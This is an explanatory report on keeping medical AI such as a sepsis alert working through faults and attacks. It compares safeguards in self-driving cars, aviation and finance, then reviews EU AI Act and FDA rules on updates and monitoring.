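
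After an attack, the cause of a shift in the data matters more than its size. A person should confirm with the wards or the laboratory that a change is real before any update goes live, even if a regulator has approved that kind of update in advance. The updated model should also pass a test on old cases that the live data feed can't alter. Until someone finds the cause, the simple score is safer, provided the attacker hasn't also tampered with the vital signs.

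Recovery then starts from a trusted copy, a version of the model that the hospital knows the attacker could not have touched. The newest backup may not qualify. Suppose engineers update the alert on days 30, 60 and 90, and on day 100 discover an intruder who got in on day 40. They have to go back to the version from day 30 and lose whatever the model learned from real patients in the two later updates. The hospital can prepare for this by keeping several old versions on a separate system, each with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone alters the file, the code will almost certainly no longer match.

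To retrain safely, the engineers must also know which data to leave out. Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it. With this record, they can remove only the data that passed through the compromised account after day 40, when they might otherwise have to discard all 60 days. Inspecting the model itself does little to reveal tampering, so it cannot replace the record.

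An attacker can also repeat an attack. In a "row hammer" attack, which Moskalenko and Kharchenko list among the threats to diagnostic systems, a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. Reloading the weights repairs the model within minutes, but the attacker can damage it again an hour later. The hospital has to shut the attacker out before switching the alert back on.

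### When is the alert restored?

The obvious criterion is a return to the earlier performance, which was 80% sensitivity for the hypothetical alert. This works well when the patient population is the same and only the system was at fault. After the unit conversion or a rollback, the alert should give stored cases the same scores as before, and any difference is a reason to keep looking for a fault.

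A model's old score is a less reliable benchmark for the retrained model when the patients or their treatment have changed. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that a model predicting death after surgery had a slightly lower AUC in live use than in its original test. The original test included outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients. Outpatients seldom die and are easy to rank below very sick patients, so part of the drop may come from the change in patients rather than from the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and that poorer discrimination can be a sign that a model is helping them.

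A repair can also make things worse for one group of patients without the overall score showing it. Suppose the hospital tests a retrained alert on 100 stored sepsis cases, 20 of them in cancer patients.

| | Old alert | Retrained alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer patients | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Other patients | 64 of 80 (80%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| All patients | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

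The total hasn't changed, but the alert now catches only half of the cancer patients, below the hospital's floor of 60%. Bilionis and colleagues recommend counting how many individual predictions flip after an update, which would also have exposed the change. A floor for each group is hard to enforce when a group has few cases. If the alert catches 10 of 20 cases, its true sensitivity could be from about 27% to 73%, so the hospital may need several years of stored cases, or help from other hospitals, to judge its smaller groups.

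A prospective check tests the repaired alert on new patients before nurses rely on it. The alert runs silently while nurses keep using the simple score, and doctors review each sepsis case within a day. The hospital could accept the alert if it catches at least 32 of the first 44 cases. An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass 91% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 60% would pass about 6% of the time. The simple score's alerts still lead to treatment that prevents some cases, so treatment still affects the results somewhat. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* proposes statistical methods for separating a real decline in a model's performance from the effects of the treatment it prompts.

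Collecting 44 cases takes 11 days. During that time the simple score, which catches 70% of cases, misses about four more patients than a working alert would. That delay is not justified for a corrected unit, because tests on the stored cases have already shown that the repair works, and a few hours of silent running are enough. A retrained model should meet the floor for every group large enough to measure and then pass the prospective check, even if its overall score on old cases is excellent. The hospital's one-day limit for returning to 80% is therefore realistic only for a corrected feed or a rollback. If the alert needs retraining, the fallback has to work for months.

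## How do other safety-critical sectors keep AI working?

The road, aviation and finance industries have each designed a safeguard against AI failure based on what happens if operations stop. A self-driving car in trouble can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so something simpler must take over. A bank can stop, but its customers still need their payments to go through. Some of these safeguards suit hospitals better than others.

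### Cars that stop when they can't go on

A self-driving car only has to handle conditions its makers chose in advance, such as certain streets in dry weather. SAE J3016, the vehicle industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls these conditions the operational design domain, according to ACT Research, a consultancy. A change in the weather, such as fog, can put a car outside its domain even if the car hasn't moved.

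When that happens, or when something breaks, the car has to reach a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. In the most automated vehicles, levels 4 and 5 on SAE's scale, the software has to reach this condition without a human driver, according to Stanford CIS (2022), a research centre on law and technology.

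The definition leaves open how safe the stop has to be. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has campaigned for years for a minimum standard. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3, the level at which a person must be ready to take over.

SAE has proposed something similar for international rules under negotiation at the United Nations. Under SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a vehicle that leaves its domain must aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it. But *ADS* (2026) points out that the UN text doesn't require companies to report a stop in an unsafe place. On that reading, a car could block a junction and still count as having reached its minimal risk condition.

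### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars waited so long that they added to the traffic jams. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters analysis, also describes videos of the cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

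Waymo (2026) gave California's regulators a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes ordinary waits in traffic, so it overstates how many stops the dark signals caused. The company noticed no serious trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests for help rose far above normal, and it suspended the service at about 5:55. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars by hand, at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

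A single car waiting for advice does little harm, because other drivers go round it and an assistant soon answers. Waymo has around 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If 1% of the 829 cars need help at any moment, the assistants have about eight requests to handle. If a blackout makes all 829 cars ask at once, each assistant has about 12 requests, and at 30 seconds per request the last car waits six minutes. The wait could easily be longer, since Waymo also runs taxis in other cities and some assistants may be off duty.

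Stopped cars can also block each other, as Smith noticed in pictures of some robotaxis from that evening. To clear such a jam, someone has to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the company's software handles each car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since the cars largely worked as designed but the rescue service was too small to help so many on the same day.

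Much of the disruption affected people who weren't using Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

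SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though it acknowledges that the city's records can't cleanly separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the power cut. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Taking the fleet out of service took time because hundreds of cars still had to get off the streets.

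Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden surges in requests. It can also tell the whole fleet about a regional blackout, so that cars at dark signals don't need to ask a human assistant, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This shortens the queue by removing a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, so it is hard to say whether it makes the streets safer. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage, but Waymo hasn't said how many crossings relied on an assistant's answer.

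The next emergency may also have a different cause. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The same week, California ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). An earthquake could also knock out the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to request help.

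San Francisco wants driverless-car companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size. California's emergency-response rules for driverless cars came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The state can now also limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Limiting fleet size makes sense after the blackout, because the danger came from having too many cars for the number of helpers.

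### A simpler pilot in reserve

Aircraft designers can't rely on stopping the aircraft to keep it safe, so they sometimes use run-time assurance. A complex controller, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft in ordinary conditions. A monitor checks many times a second whether the aircraft is approaching a limit, such as a minimum height. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller, which steers the aircraft away from the limit.

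With this design, engineers don't have to prove that the neural network is safe, which nobody knows how to do for every situation. They have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup instead. The backup can fly poorly in most respects, wasting fuel or making passengers uncomfortable, as long as it reliably keeps the aircraft from reaching the limit.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose an aircraft is descending at speed v, the backup needs t seconds to react, and it can then slow the descent at a rate a. The height lost before the aircraft levels out is

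h = vt + v² / (2a)

An aircraft descending at 50 metres per second loses 25 metres of height during a half-second delay and another 62.5 metres while decelerating at 20 metres per second squared, so the monitor has to act at a height of at least 87.5 metres. If engineers add a very large margin, the backup will interrupt safe flying. If the height reading is 100 metres too high, the aircraft hits the ground before the monitor acts, however good the backup is.

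The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a turn over Arizona. The rescue is good evidence for the takeover mechanism, but the controller that failed was human, so it doesn't show how well such a system would handle the stranger mistakes of a neural network.

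The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Developers should define the conditions in which a model will operate, then monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions and its outputs within set limits. If they can't explain a model's behaviour well enough, they can reduce the remaining risk with safeguards around it, such as run-time assurance. The guidance leaves out models that keep learning in service. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

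### Banks and the limits of downtime

British financial regulators tell firms to assume their systems will fail. As Shelby explains, a firm must identify its important services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, the most disruption it considers tolerable. It must show that it could stay within this limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The rules apply to the service rather than to particular machines, so a bank whose payment model crashes can still comply if its staff process the payments by hand.

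The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage the risks of their information technology, test it, report serious incidents and monitor their suppliers. All of these duties extend to AI systems that support financial services, because the act counts such systems as information technology. European authorities also oversee the suppliers most important to the whole sector.

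Firms often express an impact tolerance as a length of time. Shelby's main objection is that this misses an AI system that keeps running but makes bad decisions. Suppose a bank judges 1,000 loan applications a day and tolerates an outage of up to one day. If the model crashes for six hours, 250 applicants wait a little longer and the bank remains within its limit. If the model instead begins to misjudge an extra 5% of applicants and nobody notices for 60 days, the bank makes 3,000 additional wrong decisions but still remains within its limit, because there was no outage.

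On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software incorrectly. Its trading system, which used ordinary software rather than AI, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The system kept running throughout, and switching it off sooner would have saved the firm a lot of money.

Shelby therefore wants firms to set limits on correctness as well. They would regularly test a model on cases with known answers, watch for changes in its inputs, and switch to a fallback when errors exceed the limit. If the imaginary bank set a limit of 500 extra wrong decisions, it would exceed that limit on the eleventh day. The bank might still not find out for months, because bad loans take time to show up as missed payments, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

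The fallback also has to be available in practice. Shelby writes that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces the fixed rules that flag suspicious payments with a model and then scraps the rules, which leaves nothing to go back to. In another, a staffed call centre can take over from an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, until the bank notices how little the call centre has to do and cuts its staff.

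These arguments are sensible, but the paper has no data to support them. Its three cases are invented, it doesn't test the proposed method at any firm, and it doesn't count the banks that leave AI out of their resilience plans. It also somewhat overstates the gap in the rules. By its own account, an impact tolerance can limit the "duration or extent" of a disruption, and a run of 3,000 wrong decisions surely counts as extent. DORA also has firms classify incidents by the number of customers affected, damage to data and economic cost, as well as by duration. So the rules can already cover an AI that makes bad decisions, as long as someone detects the errors.

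### What can a hospital borrow?

The table compares typical cases. The column for medicine describes a tool like the sepsis alert.

| | Road vehicles | Aviation | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a safe state? | Usually, a stop out of traffic | Only on the ground | Sometimes, such as holding a payment | Rarely, because the illness continues |
| Time to take over | Seconds | Seconds or less | Seconds in trading, days for loans | Minutes to hours |
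| Speed of feedback | Seconds | Seconds | Seconds in trading, months for loans | Days to years |
| Redundancy | Spare sensors and brakes, shared remote helpers | Duplicate instruments, backup controllers, a second pilot | Older rules and staff, if the firm kept them | Nurses and doctors, if they have time |
| Who bears the cost of stopping? | Passengers and everyone stuck behind the car | Passengers and the airline, before take-off | Customers and the firm | Patients |

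Written operating limits transfer well to medicine. The imaginary hospital could state that its alert is for adults on general wards, with lactate in milligrams per decilitre and vital signs less than four hours old. Software can check each condition and switch to the simple score when one isn't met. This would catch a change in the lactate unit or a decision to use the alert on the maternity ward, but like the data-feed checks, it would miss a new virus.

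The safe stop works badly in hospitals, since a sepsis alert that shuts off leaves septic patients without its help. But the blackout is relevant to hospitals where AI defers uncertain cases to a doctor, because a new virus or scanner can also make many cases uncertain on the same day. These hospitals should have enough staff for such a day, or at least decide beforehand which patients the doctor sees first.

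Run-time assurance works in medicine where a device can measure the danger directly and a simple action reduces it. Some insulin pumps already stop delivering insulin when a sensor shows that blood sugar is heading too low. Sepsis has no such clear limit, because no instrument measures how close a patient is to it in the way that one can measure an aircraft's height above the ground.

The hospital could still borrow part of the design by running the simple score alongside the alert at all times and paging a nurse whenever either one fires. The simple score alone catches 70% of cases, so the pair would catch at least 70% even with lactate in the wrong unit. In the 15 days that System A's fault went unnoticed, the pair would have missed at most 18 septic patients instead of 30. But it would also raise more false alarms every day, and a ward whose nurses already ignore some alerts may not be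 able to handle them.

Slow feedback is the main obstacle to medicine borrowing more from other sectors. A pilot sees within seconds that the aircraft is turning the wrong way, while a hospital waits days for confirmed sepsis diagnoses.

This also complicates the impact tolerance, otherwise the easiest mechanism to copy. The hospital could decide that no single fault may cause more than ten extra missed patients. After the unit change, the alert misses 1.2 extra patients a day and exceeds that limit on the ninth day, but confirmed diagnoses would reveal the fault only on about day 15. To stay within the limit, the hospital has to act on faster but weaker signals, such as a three-day drop in the number of alerts, and accept that it will sometimes switch to the simple score when the alert is working properly.

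## What do laws and regulators require?

The EU requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible", and the US regulator, the FDA, lets manufacturers get some updates approved in advance. But neither sets a figure for how far a medical AI system's performance may fall or how soon it must recover. The imaginary hospital sets its own limits for both, with a floor of 60% and a return to near 80% within a day.

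### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts heavy duties on the providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, so the sepsis alert would very probably qualify. Under the rule in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life.

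Under the fourth paragraph, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, especially those that come from its interaction with people or other systems. The change of lactate unit is an example, because the laboratory's computer and the alert both worked as designed but the connection between them was at fault. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, but they have some freedom in choosing them. Redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, is only one way they "may" achieve robustness. A company could therefore sell the sepsis alert without a simple score to fall back on if it made the alert resilient by other means.

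The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A sepsis alert that learns from patients whose sepsis it helped to prevent has this problem. It is less clear whether the rule covers a fixed model that engineers retrain once a year, although its training data would be distorted in the same way.

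The fifth paragraph of Article 15 requires providers to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It lists poisoned training data, tampering with ready-made components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 does not explicitly require detection and response anywhere else, so it leaves both to the provider's judgement for ordinary faults, such as a broken data feed.

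Article 15 also doesn't require resilience to be measured. The instructions for the sepsis alert would have to state its accuracy, but not how long a repair takes or that its sensitivity falls to 50% when lactate arrives in the wrong unit. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the three terms in the article's title. Some vagueness is inevitable because the law covers both sepsis alerts and lifts, and no single recovery time would suit both. On measurement, the article only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods.

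Technical standards could provide more precise requirements. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. But the standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also requires the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and with product laws, such as the one on medical devices, at the same time.

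### When do the rules apply to medical devices?

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It sets two starting dates for the high-risk duties. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

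The sepsis alert falls under the later date. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is a harder case, because the Act lists emergency triage among the high-risk uses and the software may also be a medical device. The Omnibus requires such a system to follow the assessment procedure in device law but doesn't specify which date applies.

Device makers wanted a bigger change. MedTech Europe, their trade association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI got an exemption and medical devices did not. The final law moved machinery to a list of products that mostly follow their own sector's rules. It did not move medical devices, so Article 15 will apply to them directly.

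The AI Act's treatment of medical devices could still change before 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which duties under the Act can be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection, and Article 15 is among those it may limit. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to the same list as machinery (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). A company designing a sepsis alert today can't be sure exactly which rules it will have to meet.

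### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows manufacturers to use a predetermined change control plan instead. The manufacturer describes future updates and their tests when it applies to sell the device. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without applying again. FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, gives the details. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, FDA staff stressed that the plan is optional.

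A plan for the sepsis alert would begin by describing each intended update. It would state how often the update will happen, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes.

| Change to the sepsis alert | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on newer patients with the same measurements | Yes, a typical case |
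| Accept lactate results from a new make of analyser | Yes |
| Add the patient's age as an input | Possibly |
| Adapt the alert to cancer patients on the wards it already covers | Possibly, with enough new data about them |
| Extend the alert from adults to children | Probably not |
| Let the software prescribe antibiotics | No, because this changes its intended use |

The next part is the protocol, which covers data, retraining, testing and release. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. For the sepsis alert, a new version might have to catch at least 80% of 500 stored sepsis cases, including at least 75% of those in every large group of patients, and raise no more false alarms than the previous version. The cases would come from three hospitals that supplied no training data.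 The protocol also explains how hospitals will learn about the update.

Finally, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each update and of all the updates combined. One risk is that yearly retraining improves the alert overall but makes it worse for cancer patients. The pass mark for each group is meant to detect this.

FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it finds problems that the manufacturer can't resolve, it may authorise the device without the plan. After retraining the alert, the manufacturer checks that the plan covers the update, that its engineers followed the protocol and that the new version passed its tests. If so, it records the change and releases the update.

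A fixed pass mark can block an update that is better than the version in use. Suppose the patients have changed, the current alert now catches only 65% of cases, and the retrained version catches 78%. Because the retrained version fails the 80% test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and would probably need a new submission. Releasing it anyway could make the device illegal to sell. Lowering the pass mark would change the plan, which generally also requires a new submission. A sensible manufacturer would therefore allow for such cases when writing the plan, perhaps by setting a lower mark for updates that replace a failing version.

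The FDA will also consider plans that let software update the model automatically, but it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

### Monitoring after sale

FDA has been less specific about monitoring than about updates. Its nonbinding guidance on change plans includes real-world monitoring "as applicable". Manufacturers of the highest-risk devices must send FDA periodic reports. Device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but these reports do little to reveal silent failures. In September 2025 FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of medical AI in real use. It has no general rule that a manufacturer must keep measuring an alert's sensitivity after selling it, which may help explain why so few registered AI tools have a surveillance plan.

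The EU's rules are firmer. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale according to a written plan. The European Parliament and Council dropped a provision for a binding template for the plan, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A provider can pool cases from all its customers, so its monitoring should help small hospitals in particular.

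### Who has to act?

Suppose the sepsis alert also reads doctors' notes, using a language model that runs on another company's computers. That company updates its model, and the alert begins to miss patients. Under the AI Act, the device maker is the provider and is responsible for the whole system. The device maker must have a written agreement with the model company that sets out the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus lets authorities fine companies that break this rule.

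The hospital is the "deployer", and Article 26 of the Act requires it to follow the instructions and monitor the system in use. If the hospital has reason to think that the system endangers patients, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. The device maker must then find and correct the fault. But the Act sets no notice period for the model company's updates, so the device maker should set one in the contract.

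A hospital can also become a provider, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system or turning a general AI tool into one. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its AI must not become a high-risk system. If the provider of an ordinary chatbot has done this, a hospital that uses the chatbot to sort emergency patients could take on all the responsibility without any right under this rule to learn how it fails.

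The laboratory made the unit change. Neither company altered anything, and only the hospital could have known about the change in advance. American device rules apply mainly to the manufacturer, so a US hospital would also need its own procedure for telling the manufacturer about such changes.

Many hospital tools aren't medical devices. US law excludes some software, including administrative tools and certain decision aids whose reasoning a doctor can check independently. Hospitals may therefore use a program that plans beds or drafts routine notes without FDA review. EU device law covers software only if it has a medical purpose. The Omnibus also narrows the high-risk class by excluding AI that only assists users or saves them time, unless a failure would endanger health. Mondaq, a legal news service, suggests this exclusion could matter for some digital health tools.

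This boundary does not match the risks to patients well. A discharge summary that omits a drug allergy can kill someone, even if the law treats the program that wrote it as office software. American hospitals can apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to such tools, but it is voluntary and NIST is revising it.

### Does approval prevent harm or delay repairs?

Requiring approval can stop a harmful update, but it can also keep a good repair from patients for months. This conflict is mostly about retraining, and some other repairs avoid it. Correcting the laboratory's data feed happens outside the device, and under FDA's separate guidance on software changes, a change that only returns a device to its authorised specification generally needs no new submission.

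Suppose the imaginary hospital waits 90 days for approval of a retrained alert and meanwhile uses the simple score, which catches 70% of cases. If the new alert would catch 80%, the hospital misses 36 more patients during the wait than it would have with the new alert. If the new alert is faulty and catches only 50%, releasing it immediately means missing 0.8 more patients a day than with the simple score. That adds up to 12 patients if the hospital notices the fault after 15 days, and 292 if nobody notices for a year.

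Even if the review caught every faulty update, releasing updates immediately would lead to fewer missed patients on average, as long as the hospital noticed faults within 15 days and no more than 75% of updates were faulty. If a fault went unnoticed for a year, that limit would drop to 11%. Approval before release is therefore most valuable where monitoring is weak, and regulators who want faster repairs should first insist on better monitoring.

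A change plan avoids much of the delay, but only for updates the manufacturer foresaw. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't trigger a new assessment if the provider set them out at the first one. Other repairs may have to wait for a notified body, one of the organisations that assess devices in the EU. Team-NB, their association, warns that notified bodies might need a new designation under the AI Act. The Omnibus lets qualified bodies assess medical AI in the meantime, but they must apply for designation within 18 months. If too few obtain it, manufacturers could face a queue.

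The AI Act may discourage some repairs. An alert on the market before 2 August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A manufacturer whose old alert is slowly getting worse could therefore leave it alone rather than redesign it and take on all these duties. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may protect patients in public hospitals but not in private ones.

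## Does resilience mean something different in medicine?

Resilience means the same in medicine as elsewhere, but the time limit is harder to meet because it depends on the patient's illness. A hospital can meet its own deadlines and still be too late for a particular patient. Researchers disagree about whether to look for resilience in the AI, in the staff who work with it or in the course of each patient's care.

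### The patient who doesn't recover

Suppose a woman at the imaginary hospital has early sepsis. She has no fever, and a heart drug keeps her pulse slow, so high lactate is the only clear warning sign. The laboratory changes its unit for lactate at 8 a.m., just before her result arrives. Software detects the unfamiliar unit within minutes and switches to the simple score, which ignores lactate.

| Time | The model | The hospital's sepsis screening | The patient |
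|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | Out of use | Simple score catches 70% of cases | Early sepsis, no alert |
| 4 p.m. | Repaired | Alert catches 80% again | Flagged at last, but her blood pressure has collapsed |
| Next morning | Normal | Normal | Dead |

The hospital met every limit it had set. Its screening stayed above the 60% floor, and sensitivity was back at 80% within a day. The integral score, which compares actual with normal performance, was 0.96 for those 24 hours. But the woman died. If the alert had been working, it would have flagged her at 8 a.m., and prompt antibiotics would probably have saved her.

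Her death doesn't make the fallback a bad plan. On average, 1.3 patients develop sepsis in eight hours, and the simple score misses one in ten of those the alert would have caught. A fault like this therefore leads to one extra missed patient about every seven or eight times it happens. Few hospitals could do much better, but the harm to that one patient is permanent.

Medicine shares the risk of irreversible harm with domains such as aviation, but its deadlines for recovery also vary between patients. An eight-hour delay can kill someone with sepsis but makes no difference to someone whose tumour takes years to grow, so no single recovery time suits a whole hospital.

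### Should the AI adapt by itself?

Sáez and colleagues treat resilience as a property of the AI itself. They call an AI resilient if it can "adapt and react" to unprecedented, uncertain or undesired situations, either automatically or with some human help. It adapts by using new information to update what it has learned, and reacts by giving people information that helps them decide.

Their first requirement is that the system train on raw hospital records, including the errors and gaps, because a gap can be informative. During the pandemic, some patients went to intensive care so quickly that nobody did the usual blood tests, so a missing result could be a sign of severe illness. The system should also identify groups of very similar patients who had different outcomes, since it can't reliably predict the outcome for another patient like them.

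With each prediction, the system should give an estimate of its uncertainty, the reasoning behind the prediction, a list of missing information that could change it, and similar past patients whose outcomes doctors have confirmed. In everyday use, the system should continuously check its data and performance, including for separate groups of patients, and update itself when either changes.

In Sáez and colleagues' example, the AI rates the breathless student's emergency call as not life-threatening, and she dies on the way to hospital from a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. She has recently started taking the contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of clots, but the system doesn't have that information. In the resilient version, the system detects that its rating is very uncertain and asks about medicines and recent anxiety attacks. If it gets no new information, it treats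 the call as life-threatening.

This rule is sensible for a patient who can't wait, but it can delay care for others. Suppose the centre takes 1,000 calls a day and the system is very uncertain about 5% of them. The rule could send advanced ambulances to up to 50 more calls a day. If the centre's crews can make 160 such trips, the uncertain calls could take up almost a third of their capacity, and someone with a heart attack may wait longer. Like deferral, the rule also fails when the model is confidently wrong. That could easily happen here, because a breathless young woman with no lung disease is a familiar kind of case.

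Adapting helps less for the first patients with a new disease, such as COVID-19 in March 2020. If the model needs 50 confirmed cases before its ratings change, it recovers only in time for the 51st patient. Sáez and colleagues accept that such updates always lag behind events. They hope future systems will anticipate changes, but this is still a research goal.

A system that keeps changing is also hard to validate. The imaginary hospital needed 44 new sepsis cases, 11 days' worth, to check a retrained alert. If the alert updated itself every week, each version would be replaced before doctors finished checking it. Sáez and colleagues imagine regulators accepting an update that comes with a clinical explanation, such as drug-resistant infections making the system less accurate for newborns and older adults. That explains why the system needed to change but doesn't show that the new version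 is safe. In medicine, the ability to react is therefore easier to defend than the ability to adapt without supervision.

### Staff who adjust their work

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research whose best-known figure is Erik Hollnagel, looks for resilience in how people work. *Exploring links between resilience and the macro-level development of healthcare regulation* quotes its usual definition: a health system is resilient if it can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance, expected or unexpected, and so keep performing as required. The same study contrasts "Safety I", which treats safety as the absence of failures, with "Safety II", which focuses on why things usually go right and explains this by people's constant adaptation.

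*Resilient health care performance in the real world* (Braithwaite, Churruca and colleagues, 2024) describes eight such cases. In one, a home-care unit in Stockholm had 48 patients who needed palliative care when a blizzard hit the city in 2012. The staff postponed inessential work, drove through the snow in pairs and relied on relatives who lived near the patients. The nurses were used to making their own decisions, so nobody had to redesign the service first.

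Another case, from Japan, shows the difference between "work-as-imagined", the procedure on paper, and "work-as-done". Potassium chloride can kill a patient if a nurse injects it too quickly, so safety guidelines told hospitals to remove the concentrated form from ordinary wards and restrict it in intensive care. 170 of 400 hospitals still kept it in patient areas. Some patients with severe heart failure need potassium urgently but can't take much fluid, and fetching it from the pharmacy takes time. Other staff drew the concentrated drug out of syringes that manufacturers had designed to force dilution. This could save a patient in an emergency, but it also brought back the danger the syringes were meant to remove.

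Nurses make similar adjustments around AI. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was caring for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared. The nurse in charge told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument prescribed a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The alert may have been right about sepsis, but the treatment required by the protocol didn't suit this patient.

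Sometimes an AI tool depends on such work every day. *Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, is a study of Sepsis Watch, an AI system at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. The system disrupted established relationships between staff, and the hospital's rapid response nurses did most of the repair. For example, they had to find tactful ways to tell doctors about patients' risk scores. Elish and Watkins argue that people often overlook or undervalue this work.

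Hart's patient benefited before any engineer could have changed the software, which is the best argument for looking to staff for resilience. But Braithwaite and colleagues chose their eight cases to illustrate resilient performance, so the cases can't show how often staff fail to adapt, as the nurses did when they followed a bad order. Jabin argues that recovery requires a signal that something is wrong, someone with the authority to act and a workable way to do so. Hart had the signal, but he succeeded only because a doctor happened to be listening.

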